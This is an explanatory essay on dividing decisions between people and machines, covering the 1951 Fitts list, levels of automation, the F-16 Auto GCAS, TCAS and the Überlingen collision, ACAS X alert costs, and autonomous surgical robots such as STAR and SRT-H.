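# Dividing Decisions Between Humans and Robots

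## What low-level and high-level decisions are, and how they have been divided

Function allocation is the design step that assigns each task in a system to a person, a machine or both. Psychologists and engineers have worked on it since the early 1950s, first for air traffic control, and the same problem has since come up in cockpits, chemical plants, power stations and cars. A common answer, which many people would call obvious, is that machines should do the precise physical work and people should keep the decisions that depend on context or values. How well that answer holds up depends a good deal on how one defines these two kinds of work.

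A low-level task, such as steering, cutting or gripping, carries out a goal already set. A high-level decision sets the goal, the limits or the priorities for the tasks beneath it. On a car trip, deciding whether to go is high-level, and judging how hard to brake at a red light is low-level. The terms are relative, however. Choosing the route falls in between, because it serves the decision to go and also determines which lights the driver will have to brake for.

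People ordinarily call a decision "high-level" if it ranks high in the chain of command, leaves time to think, or depends on values. Often these go together. Whether to visit a sick aunt or stay at home and work comes before every other decision about the trip, the family has time to think about it, and it depends on what they care about. But if a child runs into the road while a lorry follows close behind, the driver can brake hard and risk being hit by the lorry, or swerve and risk the oncoming traffic. This decision ranks as low as any on the trip and leaves about a second to think, yet it weighs one person's safety against another's. A dispatcher who puts twelve deliveries in the shortest order makes a decision that ranks above everything the drivers do, and she may have all evening for it. But once her firm has decided to minimise distance, only arithmetic remains, and software will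 do it better than she will.

A bounded task is one whose conditions the designer knows in advance and whose success can be measured soon after. A value-laden decision is one on which people can disagree even when they agree about the facts, because they weigh the outcomes differently. Many decisions are neither. For example, a driver who hears an odd knocking from the engine has to work out what is wrong, perhaps from a combination of signs that nobody foresaw, but the answer doesn't depend on the driver's values. Much of what people call judgement is of this kind.

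The difference matters because there are two separate reasons for leaving a decision to a person. One is that the person is better at making it. That may be true of the knocking engine, but the reason no longer applies once a machine does better. The other is that the decision is the person's to make. Even if a machine could predict every consequence of visiting the aunt, the family would still have the right to decide whether to go.

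People can also build values into a machine ahead of time. A navigation program that ranks routes needs an objective function, a formula that specifies which outcomes to prefer and by how much. It might set how much in tolls a saved minute is worth. Somebody chose that rate, and the program then applies it on every trip without anyone weighing time against money again.

Finally, decision authority is the right to have one's choice carried out, including the right to overrule another party. The person or machine doing the work need not have this authority. For example, a taxi passenger chooses the destination even though the driver does all the driving.

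### The 1951 list

The best-known attempt at a general rule appeared in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited. He and his nine co-authors set down eleven abilities and credited each to whichever side was then ahead. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a study for NASA, reprints them. In slightly shortened form they run:

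| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
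| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Handling highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list is a rule that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. It later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which critiques the tradition Fitts helped to found, places the list in a larger programme of training, design and automation that aimed, among other things, to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they worked with.

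Unlike its machine column, the list's human column has aged badly. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) surveyed 249 engineering students and, through a crowdsourcing service, 2,948 people in 103 countries about the eleven statements. Respondents judged that machines now surpass people in detection, perception and long-term memory, which make up half of the human column. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring performance, but few people would claim to hear better than a good microphone or remember more than a database.

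Machines have also taken over at least part of induction. In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors wrote that nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively. Machine learning draws general patterns from examples, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. Improvisation, judgement and some manual work remain in dispute. People still outperform robots at that manual work, which the list hardly covers.

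The report had allowed for this by acknowledging that the machines engineers would build could not be foreseen. A deeper problem emerged in the early 1960s. To compare a person with a machine at some function, one has to describe what the person does in terms that also fit a machine. But anyone who can describe the function exactly enough has gone most of the way towards building a machine for it. On this reasoning, the human column contains only what psychologists do not yet understand, and it shrinks as they learn more. Fitts acknowledged this in 1962, writing that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function simply shows ignorance of psychology. He called his own attempt at a list a trap he had fallen into.

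People might keep decisions because they are more capable or because the decisions are theirs. The argument is strong against the first reason but doesn't counter the second, which is missing from the list. "Judgement" comes closest, but it is listed as one more ability, like hearing faint sounds.

### Four stages, and how far to automate each

Under the 1951 list, each function goes entirely to either the human or the machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer division into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

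A parking sensor gathers information and does a little analysis, and the driver does everything else. A navigation program collects traffic reports, works out travel times and proposes three routes, and the driver picks one and drives it. An automatic emergency brake covers all four stages, but only in one narrow situation. It measures the gap, computes the time to impact, selects full braking and applies it. A single car may contain all three devices, so no single level of automation describes the whole car.

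Researchers usually describe the degrees of automation with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 and that Johnson also reprints. At level one the person does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries it out. At level two the computer works out options, at level three it suggests one, and at level four it selects one, but the person is still free to ignore it. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level seven upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person afterwards at level seven, only when asked at level eight, and only if it decides to at level nine. At level ten the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

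Levels five and six correspond to "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", phrases often used in arguments about weapons, medicine and many other subjects. A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or has not understood the screen, only the second machine acts.

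In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control. With cruise control, for example, the driver sets the speed and watches the road while the car works the throttle.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the researchers varied who monitored the displays, who generated options, who selected one and who implemented it. People gained most from automation when the computer did the implementing, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, as it did several times, people whose role did not include implementing recovered less well.

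That is good evidence for the common answer in one respect, since carrying things out was the most useful part to hand over. But handing over that part also caused people the most trouble when they had to take it back. It is less clear whether the finding applies to control-room crews, because it comes from thirty people in a simulation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, acknowledge a frustrating gap between what models of stages and levels predict and what observers see in real operations. They would also consider teamwork and trust.

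### Whether automation replaces work or changes it

Both the list and the stages lead a designer to ask who does what. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that this question cannot lead to better coordination between people and machines because it assumes substitution, in which a machine takes over a person's task and everything around the task stays the same. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They proposed asking instead how people and machines can be made to "get along together".

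In airliners, for example, automation took over most of the physical work of moving the control surfaces and setting the thrust, as Johnson describes it, but pilots acquired new jobs. Pilots now translate air traffic instructions into a form the flight computer accepts, keep track of the autopilot's mode, and watch for conditions it cannot handle. Even the effect of a single button can be hard to follow. Pressing the button for vertical navigation may make the aircraft adjust its pitch to hold either a target speed or a target altitude, depending on where it is relative to the planned path.

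In 1994 an airliner crashed at Nagoya in Japan after its first officer and its autopilot had worked against each other. The autopilot was in the mode for breaking off a landing and was using the thrust and the horizontal stabiliser to climb. The first officer was trying to land and pushed hard on the control column. He felt resistance but did not know the autopilot was causing it, and the autopilot could not disengage in response to his push. Either could have flown the aircraft alone. The problem arose from how the designers had joined the two, so a list of what each does better would not have revealed it.

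J. C. F. de Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has defended the list with various co-authors, arguing that its critics have not read the original document. Fitts and his co-authors had already warned against assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They also foresaw that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, and they wanted human operators to have active roles for that reason. De Winter and his co-authors also argue that the list is a simple and roughly accurate description of what engineers do, since they automate routine and repetitive functions first and leave diagnosis and planning to people. On this view, newer theories of partnership between people and machines may be richer, but they do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and it is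 hard to think of an observation that would refute them.

Researchers still disagree about the list. In *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) criticize colleagues for "stereotypically rejecting" it. They also warn that systems thinking may be a trap, in which everything is related to everything else and nothing can be tested.

To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. De Winter treats the list as a theory that predicts which functions engineers will automate, and such a theory can predict well without showing whether the engineers chose wisely. Dekker and Woods attack the list as a design method, and their objection looks right in light of Nagoya. Their opponents don't really dispute the premise, since Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. But "getting along" doesn't specify who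 does what, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether the car or the driver works the brake.

### The hard part, with less practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential account of how the work changes, predates this exchange and is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator by automating everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and gets little help with them. Automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

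Bainbridge explained that an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. But he has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire them.

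Operators also need to know what the process is doing before they take control. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must step in at once doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator also cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because the owners installed the computer to make those decisions better than he does, and it is unclear what he should judge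 them by.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. She argued that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds require an automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in the air, and that fail slowly enough for a person to help. It is not a case for manual control in general. Her paper argues from examples and does not measure how often these problems occur, but regulators have taken the concern seriously. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the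 ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

People who remain alert can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Riley treated it as part of misuse, their term for over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong one of two waypoints that shared a one-letter code. The flight computer carried out the low-level task as instructed, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. According to Johnson, the crew either had too much else to do or placed false trust in the automation.

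This affects how useful it is to keep a human in the loop. Zheng and colleagues distinguish formal authority from effective influence, because whoever controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. They add that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, the approval is a formality, and the person who gives it may be blamed for an outcome they could not control. Johnson describes the same mismatch in cockpits, where pilots remain responsible for what the automation does but cannot always judge it or intervene.

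Much of this is compatible with the common answer, which doesn't depend on people being good monitors or on every entry in the 1951 list being right. The answer is that machines should carry out bounded tasks, where they are faster and steadier than people and their mistakes show up soon, while people should keep authority over decisions that depend on context or values. The reasons given are that designers can't foresee every situation, and that the people who have to live with the outcomes or answer for them should weigh them. The claim about context would be wrong if machines handled unforeseen situations better than people do. The claim about values would be harder to defend if the weighing took place within fast, low-level tasks, where no person can intervene in time. Even a sound division would be worth little if the people with authority approved the machine's choices without scrutiny.

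## Aircraft that avoid collisions by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilots may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too hard on a target or passed out in a tight turn. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), these crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of all deaths of F-16 pilots. Since 2014 the US Air Force has been equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes the controls for a few seconds and pulls the aircraft up.

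Pulling up is a bounded task, so under the common answer the machine would do it. But Auto GCAS pulls up without the pilot's approval, so it also raises the question of who has the authority to decide.

### How an F-16 pulls itself up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps in flight. The software locates the aircraft on the map, predicts its path, draws a profile of the nearby terrain and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, the autopilot takes over to avoid it, then returns control to the pilot.

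*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 NASA briefing by Skoog, describes the middle steps in more detail. The software scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach, sorts the heights by distance and keeps only the highest at each, which leaves a two-dimensional skyline. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll until its wings were level, pull up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and climb away. The calculation allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.

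The autopilot takes over when this escape path touches the skyline, with some margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the calculation. The aircraft's current path does not trigger a recovery, so a pilot can dive straight toward the ground to strafe a target without the autopilot intervening, as long as the escape path clears the skyline.

An F-16 pilot can still overrule the system, unlike the first officer at Nagoya, who pushed against an autopilot that did not disengage. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) notes that the pilot can end the recovery at any time, and that a disoriented pilot can also start one by hand. A pilot who is awake can pull harder than the autopilot does. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system saved did this and reached 7 g. Pilots can also switch the whole system off.

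### Why it waits until the last moment

Engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots often got warnings so early that they ignored them or turned them off.

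To find out how early a recovery could begin without seeming premature, the developers ran flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier designers had measured the margin in height above the ground, but Niedober and colleagues report that time worked better because one limit then fitted every aircraft. Pilots regarded a recovery as premature if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still miss the ground.

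Because of this limit, the system can't rely on a warning. Even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a useful warning has to come at least half a second too early, while pilots still find it premature. Better sensors wouldn't close that gap, because it comes from human reaction time. An autopilot reacts almost instantly, and Burns's team designed theirs to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. The pilot sees two chevrons converge on the head-up display, the glass in front of the windscreen, and hears a warning, but the recovery doesn't depend on the pilot responding.

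The machine takes control only when a competent pilot would already have acted and it is too late for a person to recover unaided, so a pilot who is flying normally gives up very little control.

The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed fifteen test pilots and found that the avoidance of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also liked its avoidance manoeuvre, which they had learned in training.

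ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, records that the system had met "fierce resistance from the pilot community". But when Niedober and colleagues asked the test pilots how much automation they would accept on the ten-level scale, 65 percent chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards. These pilots knew the system far better than an ordinary squadron would, though, and the researchers warned that other pilots might still resist it.

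Pilots could also come to trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues feared that pilots who expect it to save them every time may fly more aggressively, and that they could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. The researchers did not observe either behavior. This risk goes beyond automation bias, because pilots would be changing how they fly as well as accepting what the system does.

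### The tests and the saves

Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* quotes Captain David Kindley, the US Navy's manager for the F/A-18 Super Hornet, on why testing such a system might be expensive: "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Skoog's briefing describes one method, in which the team would simulate every run before aiming an F-16 at terrain, including a mountain called Warlock Peak. The first runs left at least 4 seconds to react. Later runs reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, though the team stopped sooner if the crew reached their comfort limit. Staff in a control room monitored the height, speed and dive angle and could call off the run.

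*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account by Shapiro from about 2016, reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups "without a single failure". Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) gives the same number of flights, with more than 1,600 recoveries in over 141 flight hours. Fabara reports more than 2,000 recoveries. The accounts don't explain the difference, and they may count different sets of runs.

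If none of 1,670 independent trials fails, we can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 1,670, or roughly 1 in 550. That holds only if the trials resemble the emergencies that pilots get into. The team tried to ensure this by flying the kinds of dive that had caused earlier crashes. They also had to test for the opposite error, an unnecessary pull-up. On the last flight, a NASA pilot flew low over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. The engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor, but the system never activated when it wasn't needed.

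The number of saves depends on when the source was written. Shapiro counted four pilots and four aircraft by May 2016. A later AFRL article gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The manufacturer's undated page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives the highest count, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In 2012 Fabara reported a forecast of 10 lives and 14 aircraft saved over the remaining life of the F-16, so the system has already saved more pilots than its backers expected.

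All these figures come from organisations that built or bought the system, and counting a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In some cases there is little doubt. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Shapiro writes that the student was less than four seconds from death when the F-16 rolled upright and climbed. Such blackouts last 12 seconds on average, and pilots need another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). A save is less certain when the pilot is only distracted, but with under a second left he would have had to notice at once.

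AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind. It can't work when the equipment it relies on has failed. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, the public debated why the air force had not yet installed Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor who cautioned against blaming the crash on its absence, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

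### When the controller and the machine disagree

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft but leaves the flying to the crew. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed, and from these the time left until the two aircraft are closest. If another aircraft comes too near, TCAS first warns the crew to look out for traffic. Then, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, it tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

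The machine chooses the manoeuvre and the person moves the controls, which is nearly the reverse of the common answer. This can create a conflict, because an air traffic controller may also be giving the crew instructions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

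The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the controller repeated his order and the crew continued down. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. When the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, he was dealing with another aircraft and didn't hear them. The two aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet and all 71 people on board died, most of them children on their way to a holiday in Spain.

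In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators criticised the late order, the staffing in Zurich and the crew's decision to descend against TCAS. They also found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

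In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller has ordered something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

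Even a clear rule would not have saved these aircraft if it had put the controller first, because he had given an order to only one of the crews. The Tupolev's crew would have obeyed him and descended, and the Boeing's crew, with no order from the ground, would have followed TCAS and descended too. Although the controller knew far more about the rest of the traffic, TCAS deserved priority because it had a coordinated instruction for each aircraft, based on more recent positions than those on his radar screen.

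The machine's logic was also faulty. It could reverse an instruction, but the conditions for doing so were too narrow to help at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending. A later version is better at detecting when one crew is not complying, and it then reverses the other crew's instruction.

### Putting a price on a needless alert

Engineers specified by hand the conditions under which TCAS would issue an alert. For its successor, ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, people instead write an objective function that assigns a penalty to each outcome they want to avoid. The penalty is largest for a collision and much smaller for a needless alert or for changing an instruction after the crew has begun to follow it. A computer then calculates which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

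Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a needless alert carries a penalty of 10, and an alert always prevents the collision. (These numbers are invented.) Two approaching aircraft have a 1.5 percent chance of colliding if nobody does anything. Without an alert, the expected penalty is 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 points. With an alert, it is 0.985 × 10 = 9.85 points, because 98.5 percent of such alerts would be needless. The machine alerts because doing so has the lower expected penalty.

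In general, if p is the chance of a collision, C its cost and A the cost of a needless alert, alerting is cheaper when pC is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when p is greater than A/(A + C). The threshold moves as people change the costs:

| Cost of a collision | Cost of a needless alert | Alert when the risk exceeds | At a risk of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | Alert |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | No alert |
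| 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | Alert |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | Alert |

Doubling the penalty for a needless alert stops the system from alerting in the same encounter, but doubling both penalties changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. Whatever the ratio, a lower alert threshold means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms.

ACAS X also has to choose between alerting now and alerting later. In the first row's case, suppose that five seconds from now it will be clear whether the other aircraft is going to level off. If ACAS X waits, it will need to alert only in the 1.5 percent of cases where the danger is real. If an alert at that point comes too late one time in five, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.015 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 3 points, well below the 9.85 for alerting now. But if the later alert failed four times in five, the penalty for waiting would be 12 points, and ACAS X should alert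 at once.

The real calculation repeats this comparison for a very large number of situations. It starts when the aircraft are closest, where the outcome is known, and works backwards a second at a time through different heights, climb rates and instructions already in force. Engineers store the results in a table. In flight, the computer looks up its current situation in the table, allowing for possible small sensor errors. The developers reported that in simulations ACAS X led to fewer collisions and fewer needless alerts than TCAS. A better method can reduce both, but once the method is fixed, reducing one increases the other.

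Auto GCAS uses no such points, but its developers made the same trade-off when they ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions. This ranking makes more sense as a judgement about pilots than as a literal rule that no number of lives could justify one needless pull-up, which nobody believes. Each needless pull-up makes pilots more likely to switch the system off, and some of those who do will later fly into the ground.

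### Why the machine has priority here

The most obvious reason not to require human approval is lack of time. Nobody could approve a pull-up with less than a second left. In the TCAS case, the crew have time to move the controls, but they can't reliably find out within 30 seconds why the controller disagrees and what the other crew will do. Requiring approval would in practice leave the aircraft on its course.

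Time alone isn't a sufficient reason, though. The driver in the first section, with a child ahead and a lorry close behind, also has only a second, and people disagree about what he ought to do. In the aircraft, the pilot and the air force that owns the F-16 agree on the goal, which is to avoid the ground. Deciding how many needless manoeuvres are worth one avoided collision is still a value judgement. But the pilots who put up with the false alarms are also the people the system protects, and the engineers could ask them in advance where the limit should be. Acceptable weights will be harder to find when a decision harms one group and benefits another, as it can when a computer ranks patients for an organ.

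Engineers can also test the result. They learn within seconds whether the aircraft clears the mountain, and they can repeat the test over a thousand times in the air and far more often in simulation before any ordinary pilot has to rely on the machine.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why these tests matter. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. There were only seconds to act, and everyone agreed that the aircraft should not stall. But MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Auto GCAS has checks meant to stop it from acting on bad data, its developers made doing no harm their first priority, and it returns control to the pilot after one recovery.

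Even in the F-16, the machine has authority over only one manoeuvre. It has no part in deciding whether to fly low or whether the target is worth the risk. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers. The Navy already has a related system on older Hornets. Major Ken Endicott, who directed operational tests of that system, told Naval Aviation News (2026) that it "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct".

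## Surgical robots and the decision to operate

Most surgical robots have less authority than the autopilot that pulls up an F-16. The best known, the da Vinci, holds a camera and instruments inside the patient while a surgeon at a console steers every movement. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put its use at about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025. A surgeon may also be steering a robot that looks independent. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports gallbladder removals on two live pigs with humanoid robots standing at the bedside, but a surgeon at a console moved the robots' instruments.

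Other robots carry out steps by themselves. The TSolution One, which prepares bone for a knee or hip implant, makes a plan for each patient and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map completed beforehand.

Researchers rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces back to a scale for autonomous vehicles. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version that starts at level 1 to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2015 to 2023.

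| Level | Name | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Not counted |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Also draws up a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Plans, performs and adjusts a procedure while a surgeon oversees it | 0 |
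| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without any human | 0 |

With the level 2 and level 3 robots, the surgeon has to review the plan or action and decide whether the robot should go ahead. In the terms used for other machines, the surgeon is in the loop when the TSolution One proposes its plan and on the loop while it cuts.

Researchers don't apply the scale consistently. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine alters the tissue by itself once the surgeon has set it up. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, whereas Lee and colleagues would put them at level 1. A high level doesn't mean the task is hard. Bone keeps its shape as the robot mills it, and the surgeon fixes the eye in place before the laser fires, so both tasks are bounded and the plan still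 fits the anatomy when the cutting starts.

### Sewing bowel and clipping a gallbladder

Soft tissue is harder for robots to operate on because it can shift from its position in the surgical plan. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists several difficulties: the patient breathes, the bowel moves by itself, organs deform when an instrument touches them, different organs can look alike, and anatomy varies from one person to the next.

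In 2022 a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had sewn together the cut bowel of live pigs through small incisions. The software worked out where the row of stitches should start and end, a person approved the plan, and the robot sewed. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR operated on four pigs and was more consistent than expert surgeons in needle placement, stitch spacing and the amount of tissue in each stitch. Consistency matters because the contents of the bowel can leak through a gap between stitches.

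STAR placed 66.28 percent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. About one in three needed another try. The Independent notes that the robot also required specially marked tissue and a highly controlled environment, help that a surgeon does without.

Krieger's group dropped the markers and the fixed plan in its next system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it on pig gallbladders outside the body (*SRT-H*, 2025). The robot did the 17 tasks that make up the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. In this part, the surgeon finds the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, closes them with clips and cuts between the clips.

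SRT-H has two layers, both trained on recorded demonstrations. The upper layer uses the camera images to generate an instruction in words for the next step, such as grabbing the head of the gallbladder. The lower layer converts that instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms. The upper layer also generates a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a true-or-false flag. If the flag is true, the lower layer follows the correction. Otherwise, it continues with the task.

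The group's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the software learned to correct itself. The researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations they deliberately put the robot into a bad position, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then showed it how to recover. In one test the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once, and the upper layer redirected it to one.

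Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot succeeds at each task 95 percent of the time. It will complete all 17 tasks without a failure in only about 42 percent of operations (0.95^17). If it can also correct nine out of ten failures, with no improvement in its first attempts, its success rate per task rises to 99.5 percent and it completes the whole sequence in about 92 percent of operations.

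SRT-H completed the sequence on all eight gallbladders it had not seen in training, with no human help. That is impressive, but eight is a small sample. A robot that fails in 30 percent of operations would still have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. SRT-H was also slower than a human surgeon, though Electronics360 describes the results as comparable to a surgeon's.

The upper layer, which the researchers call a "high-level policy", makes decisions that are more like the driver's choice of route. They aren't high-level in the sense used here, because somebody had already decided to remove the gallbladder. But a list that gave machines only the precise movements would have left these decisions to the surgeon, and the software made them correctly in all eight organs.

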